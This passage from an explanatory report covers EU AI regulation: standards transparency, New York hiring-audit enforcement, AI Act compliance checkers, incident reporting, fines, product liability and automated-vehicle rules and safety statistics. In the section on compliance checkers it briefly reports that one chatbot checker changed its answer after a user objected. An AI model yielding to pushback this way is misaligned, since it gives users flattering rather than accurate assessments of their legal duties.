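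Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and release minutes and working documents. It relied on two Court of Justice judgments. In *James Elliott* (2016) the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in access to the standards at issue. The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited in the Official Journal, so the judgments do not cover drafts or minutes. That reading of the case law is plausible, but it gives the public a right to see the text only after the important choices have been made. Anyone may comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but without seeing the discussions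 that produced it.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), records no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to use its available means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

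The Commission does not have to follow these suggestions, and its power over private organisations is uncertain. During the inquiry, Anjinho (2026) asked for a meeting on whether the Commission has legal instruments to require more transparency. A change in the law could provide them. Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the current one on standardisation.

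### What happened when New York required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best available test of a duty to assess hiring software. Since July 2023, employers there have been allowed to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may still have complied with the law, because some may not use such tools and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other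 conclusions. An employer whose recruiter reads the top thirty applications might argue that it uses the ranking in none of these ways. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is lawful.

The State Comptroller, New York's public auditor, examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints, but three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline never reached the department.

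The EU has avoided one of these weaknesses. The AI Act treats the ranking system as high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice, and the vendor has to register it, which gives authorities a list to work from. The other weaknesses could easily recur, because a vendor that misclassifies its product will not appear on that list and few applicants will complain. New York requires the auditor to be independent and the employer to publish the results. The AI Act requires neither for hiring software, although the vendor must register instructions that include the software's accuracy figures.

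### Automated compliance checkers

Small firms without lawyers often begin with a free online compliance checker that asks about their system and produces a report. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 checkers, including one from the European Commission. They ran six scenarios through the eight that use questionnaires, producing 48 reports. One scenario involved a provider of CV-screening software.

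Ten of the 12 tools covered the banned practices and the classification of high-risk systems. Articles 9 to 15 contain the main requirements for high-risk systems, but only four or five tools covered each article. The six tools whose questions depend on the user's earlier answers covered none of the seven. A vendor could therefore learn that its CV software is high-risk without being told about testing its data for bias.

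The reports were also vague. On average, 65 per cent of their sentences contained a word such as "may" or "likely". Some caution is right when how the law applies depends on facts the tool does not have, but the reports often did not identify the missing fact. Words such as "must" and "should" mostly appeared in general statements of duties, without a practical step. None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were consistent. One chatbot's classification of the same system changed from prohibited to high-risk when the chatbot used a newer underlying model, and in one conversation in the study, a checker changed its answer after the user objected.

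Tao and colleagues warn of a "false sense of compliance". This is a reasonable inference, not a finding, because they did not study what users do after reading a report. Many of the tools promise only to classify a system, and they mostly attempt that. The results are still a bad sign for self-assessment by small firms, because classification is the easy part and an authority will want to see the evidence under Articles 9 to 15.

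### What compliance costs

The available estimates of compliance costs date from 2021, before the EU AI Act was final, and differ mainly in what they count. The Commission's impact assessment put the cost of meeting the requirements at about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system that costs €170,000 to develop, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The supporting study by Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

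The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, calculated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who worked on the Commission's study objected that such calculations apply the highest cost too widely, because companies that already test and document their products would pay less and most AI systems would not be high-risk.

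The low figures seem too low for a new firm and the high ones too high for an established one. A quality management system is largely a fixed cost. At €330,000, it would equal a third of annual revenue for a vendor with sales of €1 million, but only a third of one per cent for a vendor with sales of €100 million. The cost per applicant may be tiny in both cases. The actual costs are not yet known because the high-risk rules do not yet apply.

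This fixed cost is the best argument for helping smaller firms. Besides the simplified documentation and quality management described earlier, the amendment obliges notified bodies to accept the simplified form. It also gives smaller firms priority access to the EU-level regulatory sandbox that the AI Office may set up, where companies can develop and test systems under supervision. A firm with partner or linked enterprises cannot use the simplified quality management, so a large group cannot qualify for it by putting its hiring software into a small subsidiary.

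### Too much regulation or too little protection

The cost figures lend some support to Raposo's complaint of overregulation, at least for small providers. But part of the burden comes from uncertainty about what the requirements mean. The amending regulation attributes a "heavier than expected" burden partly to the late standards. A vendor that does not know what "appropriate" accuracy means has to pay lawyers to interpret the term, and may still test the wrong thing. Finishing the standards would reduce that cost without removing any protection.

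Other critics fear that simplification has gone too far. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November 2026 to support full enforcement of the Act. The amendment kept the main requirements for high-risk systems but delayed them, so applicants have to wait longer for those protections.

One of the smaller cuts also seems to do more harm than good. A provider that registers a system as exempt under Article 6(3) no longer has to include a short summary of its reasons. It must still write those reasons down, so the change saves it perhaps an hour. Journalists, researchers and rejected applicants lose their easiest way of noticing a doubtful exemption, and an authority now has to ask for the assessment to see why the provider thought the rules did not apply.

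## Incidents, penalties and liability for harm

No assessment before sale can find every fault, so the AI Act also regulates what happens once a high-risk system has caused harm. The provider must report any *serious incident* to the authorities. Article 3 defines this as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- someone's death or serious harm to their health;
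- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" matters because a person often acts between the system's output and the harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who relies on an AI's wrong analysis of a scan and harms the patient. In another example, recruitment software discards highly qualified applicants because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the rest.

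The Act requires harm to health or property to be "serious" before it must be reported, but sets no such threshold for breaches of rights. Read literally, it would make even a minor breach of data protection law reportable. The European Commission wants reports only of breaches that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", so that authorities do not receive too many reports that need no action. One of its examples is software that excludes applicants by ethnicity or gender. But the Act does not limit reporting to large-scale breaches, and under the Commission's approach a system that discriminates at one small employer might go unreported. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act's approach to seriousness as vague.

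The European Commission's guidance on serious AI incidents was due by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) but does not appear to have published a final version.

### Reporting deadlines

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a report as soon as the provider has established that the system caused or probably caused the incident. It also sets final deadlines, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

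| What happened | Latest report |
| --- | --- |
| Most serious incidents, including injuries and breaches of rights | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. A *widespread infringement* is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A ranking system that unlawfully rejects older applicants in three countries might qualify, which would cut the vendor's deadline from 15 days to two. This is uncertain because the Commission's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions.

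For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of rights. If a hospital's AI alarm injures a patient, the manufacturer reports the injury under medical device law instead. The 2026 amendment did not postpone Article 73, but the article covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it will not apply to hiring software until December 2027.

Article 73's reporting deadlines suit a death or a power cut better than discrimination. Courts may take years to decide whether a gap in outcomes between men and women is justified, but the vendor would have to form a view within 15 days, and reporting the gap would come close to admitting a breach. Article 73 allows for doubt about whether the system caused the incident, but not about whether anyone broke the law. Authorities will probably receive few reports of discrimination.

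### Correction and recall

After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause before telling the authorities. The European Commission gives changing log files and overwriting training data as examples. A vendor that wants to fix its ranking software overnight should therefore notify the authority first and keep a copy of the faulty version.

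Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Withdrawal stops further sales, while a recall also covers copies that customers already have. If the software runs on the provider's own servers, a recall can simply mean switching it off.

The market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. It can demand documents and training data, inspect premises without warning and, if other checks have not been enough, obtain the source code. It can order a correction, usually within 15 working days, and restrict or recall the system if the provider does not comply. It can also act against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people, including by recalling it after a completed conformity assessment.

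### The AI Office as an enforcer

The 2026 amendment made the AI Office solely responsible for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and for systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first group has exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, courts and some police, border and financial uses. If a model developer sells its own ranking system, the AI Office supervises it and receives its incident reports. A national authority supervises a vendor that builds on another company's model, and an ordinary employer that uses either product.

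The European Union gave the AI Office the powers of a national authority, including the power to enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the Office can make binding. If a national authority suspects a breach by one of these companies, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

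Central enforcement makes sense for a company that sells the same system in 27 countries, because one national authority may lack the staff to examine it. But a single understaffed office could also leave a fault uncorrected in all of them. The amendment provides for "adequate resources" for the Office but does not quantify them.

The Commission's first known inquiries into AI incidents concern general-purpose models, which it supervises under separate rules. It gained the power to enforce those rules on 2 August 2026, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explains in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview with Jahangir (2026). Uuk said in November that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result.

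### Three levels of fines

Article 99 sets a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover for each level of fine. The maximum fine is the higher of the two for a large firm and the lower for a small or medium-sized one.

| Breach | Fixed sum or share of turnover | Maximum at €2 billion turnover | Maximum for a small firm at €10 million turnover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €700,000 |
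| Most duties of providers, deployers and others | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €300,000 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €100,000 |

The amendment extended the lower maximum to firms that have recently outgrown the small and medium-sized category, but only for the second and third levels. Such a firm with a turnover of €100 million can be fined up to €3 million for breaking the high-risk rules, but up to €35 million for a banned practice.

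These are maximums, and authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the firm tried to limit the harm. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a firm's average daily turnover to make it comply. For the firm with €2 billion in annual turnover, that is about €274,000 a day.

The second level covers a fixed list of duties that excludes incident reporting under Article 73 and the fundamental rights impact assessment. Member states set the penalties for breaching those two duties. The AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for any breach, listed or not, so the penalty for hiding an incident may depend on who built the underlying model.

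### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

Fines go to public budgets, and the AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation, so they must seek it under other laws. The most important new one is the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985.

It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", and the old rules applied only to products from before that date, so neither set of rules would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The EU corrected this in May 2026. An alarm sold in November 2026 stays under the old rules even if it fails in 2029, unless an update or the system's own learning has substantially modified it.

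The European Union's directive *Liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product, which settles a long dispute. Its recitals specify that this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

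Liability is *strict*, so the manufacturer must pay even if it was careful. The injured person must prove the damage, a defect, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every danger in the manual. If it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, it remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. For physical injuries, this closes much of the responsibility gap described earlier, because the claimant does not have to show that anyone could have foreseen the harm.

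Proving a defect in an AI system would still be beyond most people, so the directive helps them in two ways. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaches mandatory safety rules that are meant to prevent this kind of damage. A missing log that the law requires is enough.
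- The damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and she does not have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

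A manufacturer can also use the *development risk defence*, by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This could bring back part of the responsibility gap for AI systems, whose developers often do not understand why a model fails. But the test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, so the defence should fail if the manufacturer just did too little testing.

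The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and loss of data, unless the data is used even partly for work. Only individuals can claim. Discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses do not create liability under the directive.

### Which countries have adopted it

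Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had draft laws and seven had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has apparently finished since then, because *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes new German rules that cover apps and AI from 9 December. Austria had not put a government bill before parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

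The delay affects injured people because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. Until Austria passes its new law, its courts must apply the old one and interpret it in line with the directive as far as the wording allows.

The national laws will also differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Germany keeps the development risk defence and Finland's draft does not. Someone injured by a defect in an AI product that nobody could have discovered could therefore win in Finland but lose in Germany.

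### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive for claims based on fault, which national law governs. It would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a defendant had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission said the directive would help in cases such as discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment.

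The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

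Kokalari's reply does not address compensation, which the AI Act does not provide. From 9 December, an AI product that injures someone will be treated much like an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay, so the contrast that the Greens' Kim van Sparrentak drew between the two is not quite right either. The remaining gaps are harm during testing, before a company has put any product on the market, and harm that is neither physical nor damage to property or data. Van Sparrentak also wants a new law to cover harm during testing. In both cases, unless a more specific EU law applies, an injured person depends on national rules about fault and proof, which vary from country to country.

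### A patient injured by a faulty alarm

Suppose a hospital buys an AI alarm in 2027 in a country that has adopted the directive. An update stops the alarm from reading one type of sensor. It stays silent when a patient stops breathing, and she suffers brain damage.

The directive clearly covers the patient's injury. It requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, and the alarm's failure to sound may well count as an obvious malfunction. If the manufacturer withholds the alarm's logs, the court must presume a defect. Brain damage is a typical result of unnoticed breathing failure, so the court would probably presume causation as well. The manufacturer cannot argue that the fault arose after the sale, because it controlled the update. If a nurse also skipped a round, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation, although the patient may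 have a separate negligence claim against the hospital. The patient has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable.

Her claim is weaker if the alarm worked as designed. The hypothetical two-sensor alarm described earlier misses 12 emergencies in every 10,000 patients. Being one of those 12 does not prove a defect, and neither does the existence of a better alarm. The court would have to decide what miss rate the public is entitled to expect, so a judge, rather than the manufacturer, would determine how much risk is acceptable.

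### An applicant rejected by a biased ranking

Suppose the woman in 140th place was ranked low because the software penalises career breaks. She has lost a chance at a salary and may have suffered discrimination. The Product Liability Directive covers neither purely financial loss nor discrimination. If the rejection made her clinically depressed, she could try to claim for psychological harm, but she would have to persuade a court that an unfair ranking system is *unsafe*.

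She still has several other options.

| Route | What it can achieve | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination claim against the employer | Compensation | She needs facts that suggest discrimination |
| GDPR claim against the employer | Compensation, including for distress | She must prove a breach and actual damage |
| Complaint to the data protection authority | An order to change the practice, or a fine | No compensation |
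| Complaint to the market surveillance authority under Article 85 of the AI Act | An investigation or correction | No compensation and no right to a particular result |
| Complaint to the national equality body | Advice, and sometimes an investigation or help in court | Powers vary by country |

Her most direct claim is for discrimination. The employer cannot escape liability by blaming the vendor or by showing that it took care, because the Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that an employer's liability for sex discrimination does not depend on fault. Like the patient, she therefore does not have to prove fault.

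The applicant lacks evidence. The patient knows that she was injured and can ask a court for the alarm's logs once her claim is plausible. The applicant, however, may not know that the software penalises career breaks, and the directive's disclosure rules do not apply to her claim. She has a right to an explanation, which may show how the software treated her own application, but not how it treated the other 299.

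The amended Article 77 of the AI Act may help her. Equality bodies can ask the market surveillance authority for documents that they need for their work, and the authority must obtain them from the vendor or the employer if necessary. These could include the vendor's bias tests. Confidentiality rules may limit what the equality body can pass on to her, and the vendor will not have to produce such documents under the Act before December 2027. In Germany, applicants also generally have only two months from the rejection to make a discrimination claim.

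The sums also differ. A court may award the patient the cost of lifelong care. In Germany, a job applicant who would not have been hired even in a fair selection can receive at most three months' salary for the discrimination itself. For a post that pays €3,000 a month, that is €9,000. Few people will sue an employer for that amount without knowing whether they have a case.

A good reason to keep discrimination out of strict product liability is that the vendor does not control the employer's justification for using the ranking. But this does not justify denying the applicant access to evidence. EU legislators could extend the disclosure rules to discrimination claims that involve high-risk systems without changing the rest of equality law.

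## Automated driving

A driverless car has to brake or steer within a fraction of a second, so nobody can review its decisions before they take effect, as a recruiter can with a ranking of applicants. Safety therefore depends mostly on what the manufacturer has done beforehand. Driving is easier to regulate than hiring in one respect, because police and insurers have recorded for decades how much harm human drivers cause, and regulators can compare driverless cars with those records.

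### Two codes of ethics

In 2016 Germany's transport ministry, then called the BMVI, appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others to write ethical rules for automated driving. BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) lists 20 rules. Under these rules, authorities should license automated vehicles only if the vehicles are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which the commission called a "positive balance of risks".

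When a crash is unavoidable, the software must not choose between people by personal features such as age, sex or physical condition. It must not offset one victim against another, although the commission thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It must always be clear whether the person or the system is driving, and the car must record which, so that a manufacturer cannot later blame someone who was not in control.

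In September 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published 20 recommendations in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020). The group went further than the German commission on fairness between road users, recommending that automated vehicles reduce harm overall without making any category of road user, such as cyclists, worse off than under human driving. It also wanted companies to prevent discrimination in who gets the service, explain how their vehicles behave, and compensate victims fairly.

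Suppose human drivers in a region kill 100 car occupants and 20 cyclists a year, and automated cars would kill 50 occupants and 30 cyclists. Total deaths would fall from 120 to 80, so the automated cars would have a positive balance of risks, but they would fail the expert group's test because more cyclists would die.

### What EU type approval requires

In the EU, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval for each type of vehicle before selling it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated driving systems, and several of these conditions closely follow the ethical codes.

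| Ethical demand | Binding rule |
| --- | --- |
| Less harm than human drivers cause | The overall risk is no higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations |
| No choice between victims by personal features | The system does not weight people by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable |
| Fair treatment of people outside the car | Their protection does not rank below that of the occupants |
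| A record of who was in control | The car records when the system is switched on or off and what a remote operator does, with the time, position and software version |

The first rule is weaker than either code. It does not require automated cars to be safer than human drivers, and it refers to the "overall level of risk", so the cars in the example would pass despite the additional cyclist deaths. Manufacturers also choose their own acceptance criteria. A footnote suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation, but they may use another measure if they can justify it.

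The regulation is far more specific about individual situations than the AI Act. At speeds of up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. An authority, or a technical service acting for it, checks the manufacturer's documents and can test any requirement itself, whereas the vendor of a ranking system faces no such check before sale.

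Human oversight is reduced but remains. A remote operator can order the car to stop, or confirm a manoeuvre while the car is stationary, but may not drive it. Passengers can also request a stop.

These rules have so far covered small numbers of vehicles. Manufacturers can register at most 1,500 of each type a year in the EU. The European Commission began to lift this limit in March 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), starting with cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h, and completed the change for those cars with *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026). It had planned to lift the limit for other uses by 2026, according to a written question and answer in the European Parliament (Maran and Séjourné, 2025), but the limit still appears to apply to robotaxis.

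National traffic law is the more immediate obstacle. The EU's transport commissioner told Parliament that few member states allow self-driving vehicles on their roads and that the limit far exceeds current deployment (*Authorisation of self-driving vehicles in the European Union*, Bonte and Tzitzikostas, 2026). Seventeen countries agreed in June to coordinate testing across borders (*Robotaxis are coming to Europe*, Euronews, 2026).

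### The UN regulation and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

A UN forum on vehicle rules approved two global texts on automated driving on 24 June 2026. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals, including EU members, Japan and the United Kingdom. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes the other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Regulation No. 26 binds manufacturers only once a country writes it into national law.

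The first text is still a draft, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that entry into force was about a month away. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, under the provisional number 185. It becomes a binding regulation unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. It would require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, monitor their vehicles after sale, and show that the system drives at least as well as a competent human.

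Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses a good driver as the benchmark, requiring ministers to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher standard than the EU's comparison with manually driven vehicles, because ordinary traffic includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. It is also harder to measure, because crash statistics do not separate careful drivers from the rest.

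The British Act moves responsibility for how a car drives itself from the user to an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer. The person in the driving seat becomes a *user-in-charge*, who is generally immune from prosecution if the car runs a red light in self-driving mode. The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and must take over when the car issues a valid request to do so. If nobody in the car has this role, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator oversees the journey. A company can commit a crime by withholding safety information from the regulator.

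This arrangement largely removes the moral crumple zone while the car is driving itself. The handover is still a risk, because a user who has been reading for an hour may need more time to understand the traffic than the car gives her. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

### Why the AI Act reaches vehicles only indirectly

The AI Act leaves cars, like machinery, to their own product laws, because authorities already approved vehicles before sale and legislators did not want a second assessment procedure for the same car. Articles 107 and 109 amend two vehicle laws so that the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data and human oversight "into account" when it writes new rules on AI safety components in vehicles.

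The Commission could meet this duty and still write a weaker rule. The duty also covers only the requirements for the system, not the deployer's duties or the right to an explanation. If a robotaxi company's software sends fewer cars to poor districts, residents have little help under vehicle safety law, although the 2020 expert group asked for protection against this.

Aviation law follows the same indirect route. In November 2025 the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications that translate the AI Act's requirements into aviation terms, initially for AI that assists people or works alongside them. They do not appear to be final yet. Aviation regulators have traditionally set much stricter safety standards than road regulators. For a large airliner, a catastrophic failure must have a probability of no more than roughly one in a billion per flight hour, and engineers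 traditionally show this by analysing how each component can fail. They cannot look up a failure rate for a neural network, so EASA asks for evidence about its training data, its learning process and the conditions it can handle. EU aviation law also protects staff who report their own honest mistakes, which helps investigators learn about faults before they cause deaths.

### How many miles would prove a car safe?

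The simplest test of an automated car's safety would be to let it drive and count the deaths. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how far the car would have to drive for such a test, using the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Call the death rate per mile *r*, and assume that deaths occur independently. The probability of driving *n* miles without a death is

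(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ʳⁿ

To be 95 per cent confident that a car is no worse than human drivers, the distance must be so long that a car with exactly the human rate would complete it without a death only 5 per cent of the time. This gives

e⁻ʳⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. If one person died during that time, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

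Even good cars would often fail this test.

| The car's true death rate | Chance of 275 million miles without a death |
| --- | --- |
| Same as human drivers | 5% |
| Half the human rate | 22% |
| A tenth of the human rate | 74% |

Showing that a car is modestly safer than human drivers takes much longer. If it is 20 per cent safer, it would typically have to drive about 5 billion miles before the difference could be distinguished from chance. Human drivers would cause about 55 deaths over that distance and the car about 44. Showing that a car meets the EU's suggested criterion of one death per 10 million hours would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for the same 100 cars. The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, but manufacturers update their software every few weeks, and strictly each version would have to start again from zero.

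Regulators combine several kinds of evidence. Engineers can check on a test track whether a car stops for a dummy pedestrian, but only in situations they have thought of. They can also simulate a child running out between parked cars ten thousand times, but the results are misleading if the simulated camera detects more in low sun than the real one does, so the EU regulation requires manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible. Monitoring after sale can reveal faults that both methods missed, but only after the public has been exposed to them.

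A manufacturer compiles this evidence in a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as "a structured, evidence-based argument" that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. The UN texts rely on this method instead of a single pass mark. A safety case can include evidence that mileage counts miss, but it also lets the manufacturer present its own product favourably, so its value depends largely on whether the authority has engineers who can find the gaps.

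The limit of 1,500 cars therefore makes more sense. If each car covered 50,000 miles a year, the first 1,500 would together reach 275 million miles in under four years. During that time, a hidden fault would affect fewer people than it would in a mass-market model.

### The crash records of driverless fleets

The best data come from Waymo, which runs robotaxis without drivers in several American cities. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, a peer-reviewed study from 2025, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did.

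These differences are too large to dismiss. All the researchers work at Waymo, but an analysis of insurance claims had similar results. Researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. Claims are a useful check because they depend less on what the police or the company chooses to record.

The study cannot show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, because at the 2013 rate human driving would be expected to result in only 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles. The comparison is also limited to surface streets in mostly mild climates. Autohaus' *Autonomes Fahren in Europa* carries a headline from 18 November 2026 that Waymo had stopped its robotaxis on American motorways, where crashes happen at higher speeds. The study compares Waymo's cars with ordinary drivers, not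 the careful and competent drivers of the British Act, and another company's cars may be much worse than Waymo's.

An independent study, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), found that automated vehicles had lower odds of crashing than human-driven vehicles in most situations, but about five times the odds at dawn or dusk and twice the odds when turning. The sample was small and came from crash reports, so these figures are much less certain than a rate per mile.

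Crash counts also miss dangerous behaviour that injures nobody. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which American law forbids because children may be crossing. A fleet could pass stopped buses hundreds of times before the injury figures showed a problem.

### The trolley problem as a guide to design

In the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone steers it onto a track where it will kill one. For driverless cars, the problem becomes whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid everyone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) put such cases to people online and collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Respondents generally preferred to save more people over fewer and the young over the old, though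 the strength of these preferences varied between countries.

The German rules and the EU regulation both forbid cars from favouring the young. An online survey is a poor reason to change this, since a ban on discrimination is meant to protect people whom the majority would value less.

Engineers have more practical objections to the trolley problem. It assumes that the driver knows who will die under each option, but a car's sensors give only probabilities and may not distinguish an old man from a young one. A car can usually brake if it detects the danger early enough, and otherwise it rarely has time for a more complex maneuver. Swerving also makes the car's path harder to control and harder for others to predict. Engineers would probably save more lives by working on detecting pedestrians sooner than by working on ranking victims.

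With millions of cars on the road, even a rare situation will occur somewhere, and a car without a rule for it will still do something. But that rule can be "brake and stay in your lane", which requires no judgement about whose life matters more.

The more important ethical choices arise in ordinary driving. For example, a manufacturer must decide how much space its car should leave when overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road with oncoming traffic.

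| Gap to the cyclist | Cyclists killed per billion overtakings | Oncoming drivers killed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 metre | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1.5 metres | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The wider gap saves a life overall but doubles the deaths among oncoming drivers. Although nobody chooses a victim in any single overtaking, the manufacturer's setting determines who bears the risk across the fleet. The ban on weighting personal characteristics does not determine what the gap should be. Bonnefon and colleagues recommended handling dilemmas through principles for distributing risk, which suits this case better than the trolley problem does. They would look for a setting that puts neither group at greater risk than under human driving. If there is none, the car could wait behind the cyclist.

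The EU regulation requires cars to take road users' vulnerability into account, which supports giving cyclists more room. A car is probably also allowed to slow down more for a child than for an adult. Age is a personal characteristic, but the ban on weighting such characteristics applies only when a risk to life is unavoidable.

### The Uber crash of 2018

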